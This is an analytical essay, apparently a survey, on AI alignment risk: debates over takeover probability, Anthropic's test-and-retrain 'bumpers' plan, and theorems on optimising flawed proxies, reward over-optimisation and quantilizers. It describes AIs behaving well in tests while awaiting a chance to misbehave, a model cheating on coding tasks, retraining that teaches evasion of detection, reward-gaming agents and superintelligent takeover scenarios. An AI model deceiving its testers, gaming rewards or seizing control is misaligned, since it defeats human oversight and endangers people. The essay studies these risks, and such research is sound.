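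Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would have many more options. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's capabilities while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more important work. It would still have to move from safe situations to dangerous ones, but not at the same time as a jump in intelligence.

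Carlsmith acknowledges a major weakness in the comparison with image classifiers. A classifier doesn't try to mislead the people testing it, but an AI might behave well in tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. His argument about new situations applies only if developers have ruled out this kind of deception. He also says that an AI that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than a classifier.

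### MacAskill's objection to the book

The philosopher Will MacAskill complained in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that they treat imperfect alignment as if it were catastrophic misalignment. He thinks there is plenty of evidence that AIs don't always do what users want, but little evidence that they will try to take over. Even an AI that wanted something worthless, such as paperclips, might be safe if it disliked risk and kept its promises. People could offer it a deal, and it might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything.

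A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares replied that the problem is the new options AIs will keep finding as they become more capable, rather than imperfection as such. Behaving well enough to keep customers doesn't show that an AI will choose well among options nobody foresaw. Risk aversion may not help either, because taking control is sometimes the safer choice for the AI. If it left people in charge, they might build another AI that is less risk-averse and endangers it. The colleague added that present alignment work is relevant to superintelligence but insufficient.

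MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of disaster. Researchers may get help from AIs, and they may gain time by restricting AIs or making deals with them. He puts the risk of AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10% and recommends many measures that each help a bit, including ways to slow AI progress when it is fastest. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares argue current techniques must fail, not just that they might. MacAskill's question is a good reply to near-certainty of disaster, but it doesn't show that his own estimate is right.

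One blogger who shares MacAskill's outlook gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that further research fails too, 40% that nobody shuts AI down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI can then kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying these gives about a 2.6% chance of that outcome. If progress halved the chance that further research fails, the total would also halve, to 1.3%, so research would lower the risk even without guaranteeing alignment.

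Harms's warning about multiplying related premises applies here. If ordinary training failed because the AI was good at deceiving people, further research and warning signs would also be less likely to help. A risk estimate that left out this connection would be much too low.

### Barak's "robust reasonable compliance"

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, also thinks people should aim for something easier to check than good values. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he says AIs should follow a detailed specification to the letter where it is clear, and elsewhere follow its spirit in a way that ordinary people, such as jurors, would find reasonable. They should appeal to higher principles only to fill gaps. Their compliance also has to be robust, meaning it holds up even when someone hostile supplies part of the AI's input.

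Barak measures reliability in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines. Each extra nine removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. If AIs made a million important decisions a day, three nines would mean 1,000 failures a day, and seven nines would mean one every ten days. Roughly one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, which is about seven nines. But aviation took 50 years to reduce deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold, and Barak doesn't think AI developers have that long.

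This is a clear example of safety as a matter of degree, but counting failures works well only if people can survive each one. A single failure that let an AI take over would matter more than any number of small mistakes. Barak acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to achieve robust compliance, or how to automatically find and resolve contradictions in a specification.

Barak's approach also has a moral drawback. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false, and he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. An AI built to Barak's design would not overrule its chain of command for moral reasons, as Petrov did. Barak accepts this because he wants people to decide when to break the rules. One of his readers objects that a superintelligence might have good reasons that no person could understand, just as nobody can explain most human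 concepts to an ant. A jury couldn't then judge whether its action was reasonable.

Barak goes further than Carlsmith and argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. He thinks the damage an AI can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. If aligned AIs have far more computing power than unaligned ones, they could probably discover dangerous technologies first and prepare defences. On this view, each additional aligned system helps. But if most AIs share the same hidden flaw, the AIs preparing those defences may be unaligned too.

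### Catching and redoing failed training

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way to align early AI systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. Developers would train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, then check it for misalignment with many different methods, including interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. They would release the model only once the signs had stopped, and would keep monitoring it afterwards.

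Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7. The company tested partly trained versions, found that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing its training. The proposal assumes that repeating the process will fairly soon produce a model with no warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

The second hypothesis depends heavily on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose half of all training runs do, and the tests catch 90% of misaligned models without ever flagging an aligned one. Of every 100 models, 50 aligned and 5 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being misaligned. Tests that catch 99% would reduce this to about 1%. But if only 1% of runs produce an aligned model, passing the first set of tests lowers the chance of misalignment from 99% to about 91%, and passing the better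 tests lowers it to about 50%, which is still too high to trust the model.

Repetition can also weaken the tests. Each time developers change the training because of a warning sign, they may make the next model better at avoiding detection without making it better aligned. If the tests came to catch only 50% of misaligned models instead of 90%, the chance that a passing model is misaligned would rise from 9% to 33% in the first example. Anthropic thinks developers with a full set of excellent, varied tests might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three tests, a handful of repetitions could be too many.

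Anthropic argues that no model at this level of ability could evade half a dozen good methods at once. Part of its evidence is that, up to 2025, it had seen essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. That is encouraging, but it comes from less capable models than the plan is meant for. Anthropic expects both hypotheses to start failing once AIs are much better than people at reasoning about safety.

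### Using AIs to solve the harder problem

Carlsmith and Anthropic both hope that partly understood AIs will help researchers align more capable successors. Carlsmith thinks AIs that follow instructions about as reliably as current models could do a great deal of useful research. This would make partial progress much more valuable, since a modest improvement in today's methods could lead to better methods later. But he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives, and he wants the earlier AIs to work on a way to avoid it.

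Critics who side with Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI too weak to notice that its goals conflict with people's is probably also too weak to solve alignment. But an AI might be good at running experiments and finding flaws in training without thinking much about its own goals, so the objection is weaker if much of the work is of this kind than if it needs one deep insight.

Barak expects AI to help with safety research, but he doubts it will have time to solve alignment before powerful AIs are in wide use, because progress is too uneven and too many companies and countries are competing. He also expects safety to require a lot of infrastructure built in advance. In computer security, for example, finding a flaw is of little use without a way to distribute the fix. He therefore wants developers to devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety from now on,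 instead of waiting for better AIs to do the work.

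## Does optimising a nearly right objective give nearly right results?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect terrible results from an AI that searches hard for the best option by a slightly wrong standard, while MacAskill objects that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic. Researchers have proved theorems that seem to support each side. These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how wrong a proxy objective can be in the situations an AI can reach.

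### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that works for a person. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and a state s lists the amount of each. Their utility, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ. The person can describe only J of the L attributes to the robot, so the robot gets a proxy that depends only on those J. The robot then raises the proxy as far as it can.

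The paper's first theorem shows that if the robot settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This isn't necessarily bad, since the lowest value might be acceptable.

Their second theorem gives the condition under which it is ruinous. Take the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as some level u, written {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}. Suppose this set is *compact* for every u, which means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, provided that some neglected attribute can fall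 far enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, a robot could push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or better.

The condition fails if the attributes are perfect substitutes. Suppose utility is the sum of the attributes and every unit of every attribute uses the same amount of resources. The robot can then move a thousand units from one attribute to another without changing the total. The theorem therefore requires trade-offs that get worse as the robot pushes them further. Most things people value seem to involve such trade-offs, since a second meal is worth less than the first.

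### One omission, two measures of value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers give the system a proxy that includes only revenue and quality.

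Suppose revenue and quality each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7. These starting amounts are invented, and the other figures follow from the formulas.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy increases with each row of the table. True utility also increases at first, peaks when the four attributes are equal, and ends lower than it started. Someone who saw only the first half would conclude that the proxy was working well.

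The final loss is moderate, however. If neglected attributes stop at zero, a proxy that sums one of the four attributes ends with a utility of 10. A proxy that sums two ends with 14.1, three with 17.3 and all four with 20. (These figures are not in the paper. The system divides its budget equally among the J attributes in its proxy, so each gets 10/√J and the total is 10√J.) Each attribute the designers include improves the result, so safety is a matter of degree here. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as a case of their second theorem, but in this example utility can't fall without limit. A negative amount of well-being would also have a positive square, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero.

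If utility is instead the sum of the logarithms of the four amounts, with everything else the same, then optimising a proxy that omits any one attribute pushes that attribute's amount towards zero, and utility falls without limit. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so this utility ranks outcomes in the same order as the product in the earlier budget example.

Most of the damage in this version comes at the very end of the search. Suppose the proxy covers three attributes and well-being has fallen from 5 to 1. Utility has dropped only from 6.4 to 5.2, and the proxy attributes are already at 99.5% of the highest level they can reach. To gain the last half per cent, the system has to reduce well-being from 1 towards zero, and each tenfold reduction lowers utility by about another 2.3 points. A system that stopped at 99.5% would do fairly well with the same flawed proxy.

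The second theorem also covers only proxies that omit an attribute entirely. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives well-being 90% of its proper weight. With the plain sum, maximising this proxy gives a utility of 19.98 instead of 20. With logarithms, it gives 6.436 instead of 6.438. A modest error in a weight lowers utility very little in either version, and the two versions differ sharply only when the weight is close to zero.

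### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who looks at the world at regular intervals and each time either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy a vast amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, because then only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss. So they assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers a neglected attribute only to free up resources for the attributes in its proxy.

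With an efficient robot, the person can make progress by choosing the attributes that currently matter most. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), or roughly how much utility a small increase brings for the resources it uses. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, any small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. In the website example with the plain sum, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes matter most. Revenue and quality are the scarcest at the start, and improving a proxy made of those two also improves true utility until all four attributes reach 5. If the person stops the system there, the total is 20, the highest possible. If the system keeps optimising the same proxy, the total falls to 14.1.

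The guarantee depends on how fast the system acts relative to how often people check it. If it went from the first row of the table to the last between two checks, people would be worse off than before they switched it on. People also need to know which attributes matter most at the moment, though they never have to write down everything they care about. The system must also let them change its proxy, which a powerful AI might not do.

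Another approach is to make the robot hold all the neglected attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. But designers would have to protect a large set of attributes they haven't managed to list, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a difficult problem. The approach would also be useless in the website example, where the four attributes already use up the whole budget, so none can rise unless another falls. Combining the two approaches works better. If the person repeatedly gives the robot the most and least sensitive attributes as its proxy, and the robot holds the rest fixed, the world converges to the best possible state. The proof assumes that utility has diminishing returns and that costs rise in a regular way.

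### Rewarding the means to an end

A proxy can also fail by including too much. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. If the assistant wrongly assumes that she likes them, it will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

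The main example shows how badly this can go. A robot spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns nothing. At each step that it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε. It then passes through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point, and reaches the goal, where it earns M points, before returning to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state, losing 1 point per step.

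If M is 20 and ε is 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 19 points. That is about 1.12 points per step, which is the best the robot can do. The worst it can do is stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns −1 point per step.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state x points instead of −1, because people see reaching it as progress. Under the proxy, the cycle earns (20 + x)/17 per step and staying put earns x, so staying scores higher if x is more than 1.25, or Mε/(1 + ε) in general. Raising x from 1.2 to 1.3 therefore changes the robot's behaviour from the best possible to the worst. At x = 1.3, the proxy rewards for the three states (0, 1.3 and 20) still have a correlation of 0.995 with the true rewards (0, −1 and 20).

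The margin depends on how hard it is to get back to the goal. If the robot could always leave the common state on its first attempt, it would get stuck only if x exceeded 10. If leaving took 100 steps on average, an x of 0.2 would be enough for it to get stuck.

Marklund and colleagues describe the error more generally as mixing *reward*, how good a state is in itself, with *value*, which also counts what the state leads to. Up to a change of scale, the proxy is (1 − β) × reward + β × value, where β is how much it confuses the two. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the robot's behaviour flips when β passes about 12.6%. They prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to the worst behaviour if M is large enough and ε small enough. For β = 10%, M above 900 and ε below 1/30 are enough. For β = 1%, the proof requires M above 90,000 and ε below 1/300, so it shows that very slight confusion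 is ruinous in rather extreme environments but doesn't cover milder ones.

A common way of learning rewards from people's choices can completely confuse reward with value. Developers ask people to compare two short pieces of behaviour, then fit a reward function as if people judged only what happens within each piece. But people also consider where each piece is heading. Marklund and colleagues show that with single-step pieces and unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. In their example with ε = 1/15, optimising this learned reward produces the worst behaviour whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.08 points. With longer pieces, the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value.

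They expect trouble in environments where the AI can't often visit some high-reward states but can easily revisit other states that lead towards something good and are unrewarding in themselves. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* is one such environment, because the player climbs a ladder to get a key and the game ends when the level is complete. In an earlier experiment, an agent with a learned reward function stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that earns reward when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It might keep prompting one-minute successes and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would stop coming. They acknowledge that a well-intentioned provider would notice and fix this, though another such problem might then appear.

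### Why the jump is not boundless

The loss in the three-state example is sudden, but it isn't larger than the error that causes it. If a proxy is never wrong by more than δ points in any state, the policy that is best by the proxy averages at most 2δ points less true reward per step than the best policy. Scoring the best policy by the proxy instead of the true reward lowers its score by at most δ. The robot's chosen policy scores at least as well by the proxy, and scoring it by the true reward lowers its score by at most another δ.

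When the robot's choice flips, the proxy is wrong by 2.25 points in one state, and people lose about 2.12 points per step. That error is large compared with what the robot can earn, which is only 1.12 points per step because it so rarely reaches the 20-point goal. So the result can jump from perfect to terrible while the loss stays within a limit proportional to the error.

This also explains the difference between the two versions of the website. With the plain sum, a proxy that ignores well-being can be wrong by at most 10 points, because well-being can't exceed 10. With logarithms, the proxy can be wrong by any amount, so a limit proportional to the largest error gives no protection.

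### Limits based on average error

Requiring a proxy to be nearly right everywhere is very demanding. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) instead proves a limit that depends on an average over a sample of situations. It compares reward functions directly rather than only observing an AI's behaviour, because an AI with a wrong objective can still behave well in one setting, as with the warehouse robot and its red labels.

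Their measure, called EPIC, compares the rewards that two functions give to *transitions*, each of which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. It first removes differences that can't affect behaviour. One such difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here Φ says how promising a state is, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Shaping pays an AI for entering a promising state and charges it for leaving, so it is a safe way to reward progress. After removing it, EPIC takes the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards and converts it into a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. The main theorem is:

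regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true rewards, and K is the *coverage constant*. If the other quantities stay fixed, halving the distance halves the greatest possible regret. This is a form of proportionate safety, but it applies only to the upper bound, and the actual regret may still jump below that bound.

K measures how differently an AI behaves from the sample that people used to compare the reward functions. It has to be large enough that no transition is more than K times as likely under the best policy for either the true reward or the proxy as it is in the sample. If the sample covers every conceivable transition evenly, K is at most |S|² × |A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

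This number grows quickly. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions has 100 states, so K could be as high as 40,000. Suppose γ is 0.95, the size of the rewards is 1, and every single reward is between −1 and 1. The theorem then limits regret to 12.8 million times D. But total discounted reward lies between −20 and 20, so regret can't exceed 40 anyway. The theorem therefore gives a tighter limit only if D is below about three in a million. A larger distance may still be safe, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

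K can be enormous for an AI that seeks out unusual states. Suppose rewards are +1 or −1 equally often, and the proxy has the wrong sign on one transition in a billion. Ignoring the shaping step, D is the square root of one billionth, or about 0.00003, so the two reward functions look almost identical. If those transitions are where the proxy scores highest, an AI that optimises hard may make one of them every time. K is then at least a billion, and K × D is at least about 32,000. If the errors were rarer, D would be smaller but K × D would be larger. If one of those transitions had zero probability in the sample, no value of K would be large enough, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

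### An objection to EPIC

*STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) accepts the theorem but argues that it limits the wrong quantity. EPIC compares the loss with the overall size of the reward function, but *STARC* argues that the loss should be compared with the gap between the best and worst results the AI could achieve. Suppose a reward function gives enormous rewards to events that can't happen, while the best and worst available policies differ by only 1 point. Losing that point is a tiny loss relative to the size of the function, but it is the worst possible result. *STARC* proves that EPIC gives no limit on worst-case regret measured relative to that gap.

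"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" proposes a family of distances between a proxy and the true reward that bound the harm from optimising the proxy. A STARC distance d accounts for how the environment works, so it ignores rewards for impossible events. Suppose a second policy scores higher on the proxy than a first. Switching from the first to the second then lowers the true reward by at most U × d × (best − worst), where best and worst are the highest and lowest true rewards any policy can achieve and U is a constant for the environment. For some such pair of policies, the switch lowers the true reward by at least L × d × (best − worst), where L is another positive constant. So the worst-case loss, or regret, is small relative to that range if and only if the distance is small.

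In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions, the distance between reward functions under a standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Tests in such small environments provide little evidence about how well anyone could estimate such a distance for a large AI system.

The principle behind STARC explains the three-state example. The robot can earn 0 per step by staying in the common state, −1 by staying in the intermediate one, or 1.12 by going round the cycle. Under a proxy with x = 1.3, these options earn 0, 1.3 and 1.25. The two reward functions look very similar as lists of numbers, but they rank the robot's options quite differently. Developers therefore can't tell whether a proxy is nearly right without knowing what the AI will be able to do.

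Reward distance measures such as EPIC also need data, which may cover only a small share of the possible transitions. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that an agent on a ten-by-ten grid that moves only to neighbouring squares will make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. EPIC becomes unreliable when coverage is this low. They ran EPIC's first step 1,000 times on reward functions that differed only by shaping, which EPIC should treat as identical. The results had a standard deviation of 0 with full coverage, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

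Their own distance relies more on transitions that the sample is likely to contain, and they could use it to identify equivalent reward functions from much less data. They also prove that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does. Their method makes it easier to measure a distance from patchy data, but it can't show what people would think of situations that nobody has sampled. An AI with a wide range of options may find its highest-scoring plans in those situations.

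### How hard a system optimises

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *over-optimisation* as the stage at which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, reports the best-known measurements, which come from language models. In ordinary training, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Asking people about every answer would be expensive, so the team used a fixed "gold" reward model in their place. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

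They measured optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is how far the language model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. As the divergence grew, the gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then levelled off and fell. The paper notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments produce very similar curves.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the curve as R = d(α − β log d), where R is the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. (This β is unrelated to the one in the three-state example.) With natural logarithms, the score peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level where log d = α/β. Whatever the constants are, d is therefore about 2.7 times as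 large at the point where the gains have disappeared as at the peak. The formula was fitted to experimental data, so it may not hold far beyond the range of those experiments.

The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the general shape is better established than the exact equation. One suspected cause of over-optimisation was that models learn to write longer answers because raters tend to prefer them. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

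These experiments support a graded view of current language models. Quality declines gradually after the peak, and developers who test as they go can stop near the peak, but they can't easily calculate the stopping point in advance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that the 2022 experiments varied the amount of preference data without finding a clear law for its effect. A lower gold score also means only that another model judged the answers to be worse. The language model couldn't gain a great deal by doing something disastrous in any of these experiments.

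### Rare but very large errors

Whether more optimisation helps or hurts also depends on how often the proxy's errors are very large. Suppose an AI picks the option with the highest proxy score from n options. Each option's proxy score is its true value plus an error. True values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent of them.

In the first case, the errors follow the same bell curve as the true values, so they are *light-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. The option with the highest proxy score then has an average true value of about 1.1 when chosen from 10 options, 2.3 from 1,000 and 3.4 from a million. On average, half of the winner's score is error and half is true value, so searching more options keeps improving the result.

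Now suppose that one option in 1,000 is overrated by more than 1 point, one in 10,000 by more than 10, one in 100,000 by more than 100, and so on. These errors are *heavy-tailed*. With 10 options, the AI rarely meets a large error, and its choice has an average true value of about 1.5. With a million options, the largest error is typically about 1,000 points, while hardly any option has a true value above 5. That error decides which option the AI chooses, so its choice is on average hardly better than a random one.

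In this example, the search brings people back to an average result and no lower. It could end in disaster only if the options that the proxy overrates most were also bad ones. This can happen if the proxy is a measurement that an AI could tamper with, because the options that raise the measurement most might include taking control of it. Disaster is less likely if the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to harm.

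A limit on KL divergence doesn't necessarily prevent this problem. Suppose a model takes some disastrous action once in a million times, and training raises that to once in a hundred. The action is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08, because the model behaves as before in nearly every case. If the proxy reward for that action is high enough, the gain in reward will outweigh the KL penalty.

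### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts with a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as the plans people would suggest for a task. It ranks these plans by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so q = 0.1 means the best-scoring tenth. This limits how much more likely any plan can become than it was in the original distribution.

A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of plans, which makes each of those plans 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. Therefore, for any measure of harm that is never negative, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If people's plans cause a disaster once in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000. This holds however badly the proxy rates the plans, and even if nobody knows which ones are dangerous. In EPIC's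 terms, a quantilizer keeps the coverage constant low by design.

The drawback is a weaker search. The table below uses the light-tailed errors from the previous example, and its figures are again only illustrative.

| Fraction q | Average true value of the choice | Greatest increase in expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | None |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 10 times |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 100 times |
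| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 1,000 times |

Each step down the last three rows raises the true value by about half a point or a little more and multiplies the limit on expected cost by ten. Someone who knew how dangerous ordinary plans were could choose q accordingly. If ordinary plans had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, q = 0.1% would allow that chance to rise to one in a thousand, which might be far too high for an AI that could take over.

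The guarantee is only as good as the starting distribution. People's plans for a small task may be quite safe, but nobody has much experience planning how to manage a superintelligence. A quantilizer also can't choose a plan that the starting distribution never produces, so it isn't suited to work that needs ideas no person would have.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each action separately. Each action could become ten times as likely, so the whole sequence could become ten billion times as likely. A quantilizer that ranks complete ten-step plans and picks one from the top tenth can make the sequence at most ten times as likely, but it has to commit to a plan before it sees how the first steps turn out.

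## What if an AI cares about people a little, or almost correctly?

The theorems about flawed proxies mostly concern a system that pursues a single score. A powerful AI might instead have many preferences, some of them partly about people. It might put a tiny weight on exactly what people want, or a large weight on something close to it. These differ as much as a will that leaves you 1% of an estate and one that leaves everything to a stranger with almost your name. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this distinction in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they say that loading part of human values into an AI isn't the same as loading all of them with a low weight.

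### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to leave them any sunlight. He is replying to people who expect superintelligence to be harmless because the solar system is so big that an AI would leave Earth alone. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, and he calculates what it would lose by leaving a gap for Earth.

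Earth blocks sunlight over a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. At Earth's distance d from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so Earth intercepts (R/d)²/4 of the Sun's output. With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this share to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who would hardly miss the money but still won't send it to you.

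Commenters on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's claim is narrower: Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and his wealth alone doesn't make him care about any particular one. But his wealth does mean that he needs only a very weak reason to give a small part of it away.

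Suppose an AI values the Sun's whole output at 1 and any part of it in proportion, and adds a bonus of w if people survive on a sunlit Earth. It will let sunlight reach Earth if w is greater than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the fraction of the Sun's output that Earth receives. Whether people survive then depends only on whether the AI's concern for them exceeds this extremely low threshold. Concern beyond that might get them more than one planet.

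An AI might care about people too little to keep them alive. One billionth of the Sun's output is about twice what Earth receives, but one trillionth is only about 0.2% of what Earth receives, which would leave the planet frozen. That is still about 380 terawatts, nearly 500 times the 800 gigawatts that Yudkowsky estimates human bodies need. An AI that cared at that level might keep people alive in artificial habitats, although growing food wastes most of the light it uses, so the real margin would be smaller. One commenter argues that if an AI would pay only $1 for your survival, you would die if moving you off a doomed planet cost more.

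### Christiano and Soares on small amounts of kindness

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would destroy them because living things contain usable energy and because people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival. He adds that making an AI care about them even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that everything depends on this last claim. He guesses that an AI could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth by killing everyone, so even a very weak preference about people, for or against, would outweigh the gain. Sparing them would mainly delay the AI. He thinks keeping Earth livable might slow its growth by about a month, which would hardly reduce the resources it could eventually reach. For comparison, a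 trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and honouring gods they doubt exist.

Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. He thinks indifference is a less likely cause than conflict. An AI at war with another AI might kill people because it needed to grow a few days faster to win, and a fairly weak AI might kill them because it couldn't control them otherwise. An AI might also have preferences that conflict with people's survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre.

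Conflict matters because it increases how much an AI must give up to spare people. Suppose we know only that w, the weight the AI puts on people, is between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³, with each power of ten equally likely. If sparing people means giving up only the sunlight that reaches Earth, the chance that the AI cares enough is about 53%. If a war raised the loss to a millionth of everything the AI wants, the chance would fall to 25%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the possibility that w is exactly zero.

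Christiano cites humans as evidence that w might not be zero. They are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. Humans also have many messy preferences, which makes it more likely that kindness is among them. Since such a small amount of kindness takes almost no resources, neither evolution nor training would put much pressure on a mind to lose it.

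Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on many accidents. By Christiano's account, these include ancestors who needed to trade favours, couldn't track kinship exactly and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look more common. Suppose there are ten such features and each occurs independently in half of all minds. If any one of them is enough for a trace of kindness, all but one mind in 1,024 will have some, but if all ten are needed, only one in 1,024 will. Christiano thinks the features add up, which is closer to the first case, but nobody knows whether they do.

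He does find one of Yudkowsky's points compelling. Evolution shaped people's motives while they were fairly stupid and mostly stopped before they could reason their way past their kinder habits, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become smarter. But continued training would remove kindness only if kindness lowered an AI's score.

### What the slight concern would be for

Soares's main reply is that an AI could care a little about something near what people want without doing them much good. He would concede that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on people "in precisely the right way" might well give them an enjoyable future. But an AI might instead grant every wish, so that only the people who wished most carefully survived. It's also unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, or whether the AI should let the baby grow up first.

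He doubts that people are kind in the required sense either. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. Conservationists might similarly eliminate parasites that eat their hosts alive. One participant in the exchange said he wished chickens well but wouldn't mind a future without any. The human example is therefore better evidence that intelligent minds can care about weaker ones than that they would leave them as they are.

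Suppose an AI sets aside a billionth of its resources for happy, human-like beings. A real person counts as one such being and takes 1,000 units of resources to support, while an artificial copy optimised to fit the AI's idea of a happy human takes 1 unit. The AI can support 1,000 times as many beings by making copies, so it uses the whole share on them. If it cared a thousand times more, it would make a thousand times more copies and still support no real people. On this argument, making the AI care more doesn't help real people until it cares about the right thing. But if the AI cared about the particular people who already exist, copies wouldn't count and the whole share would go to those people.

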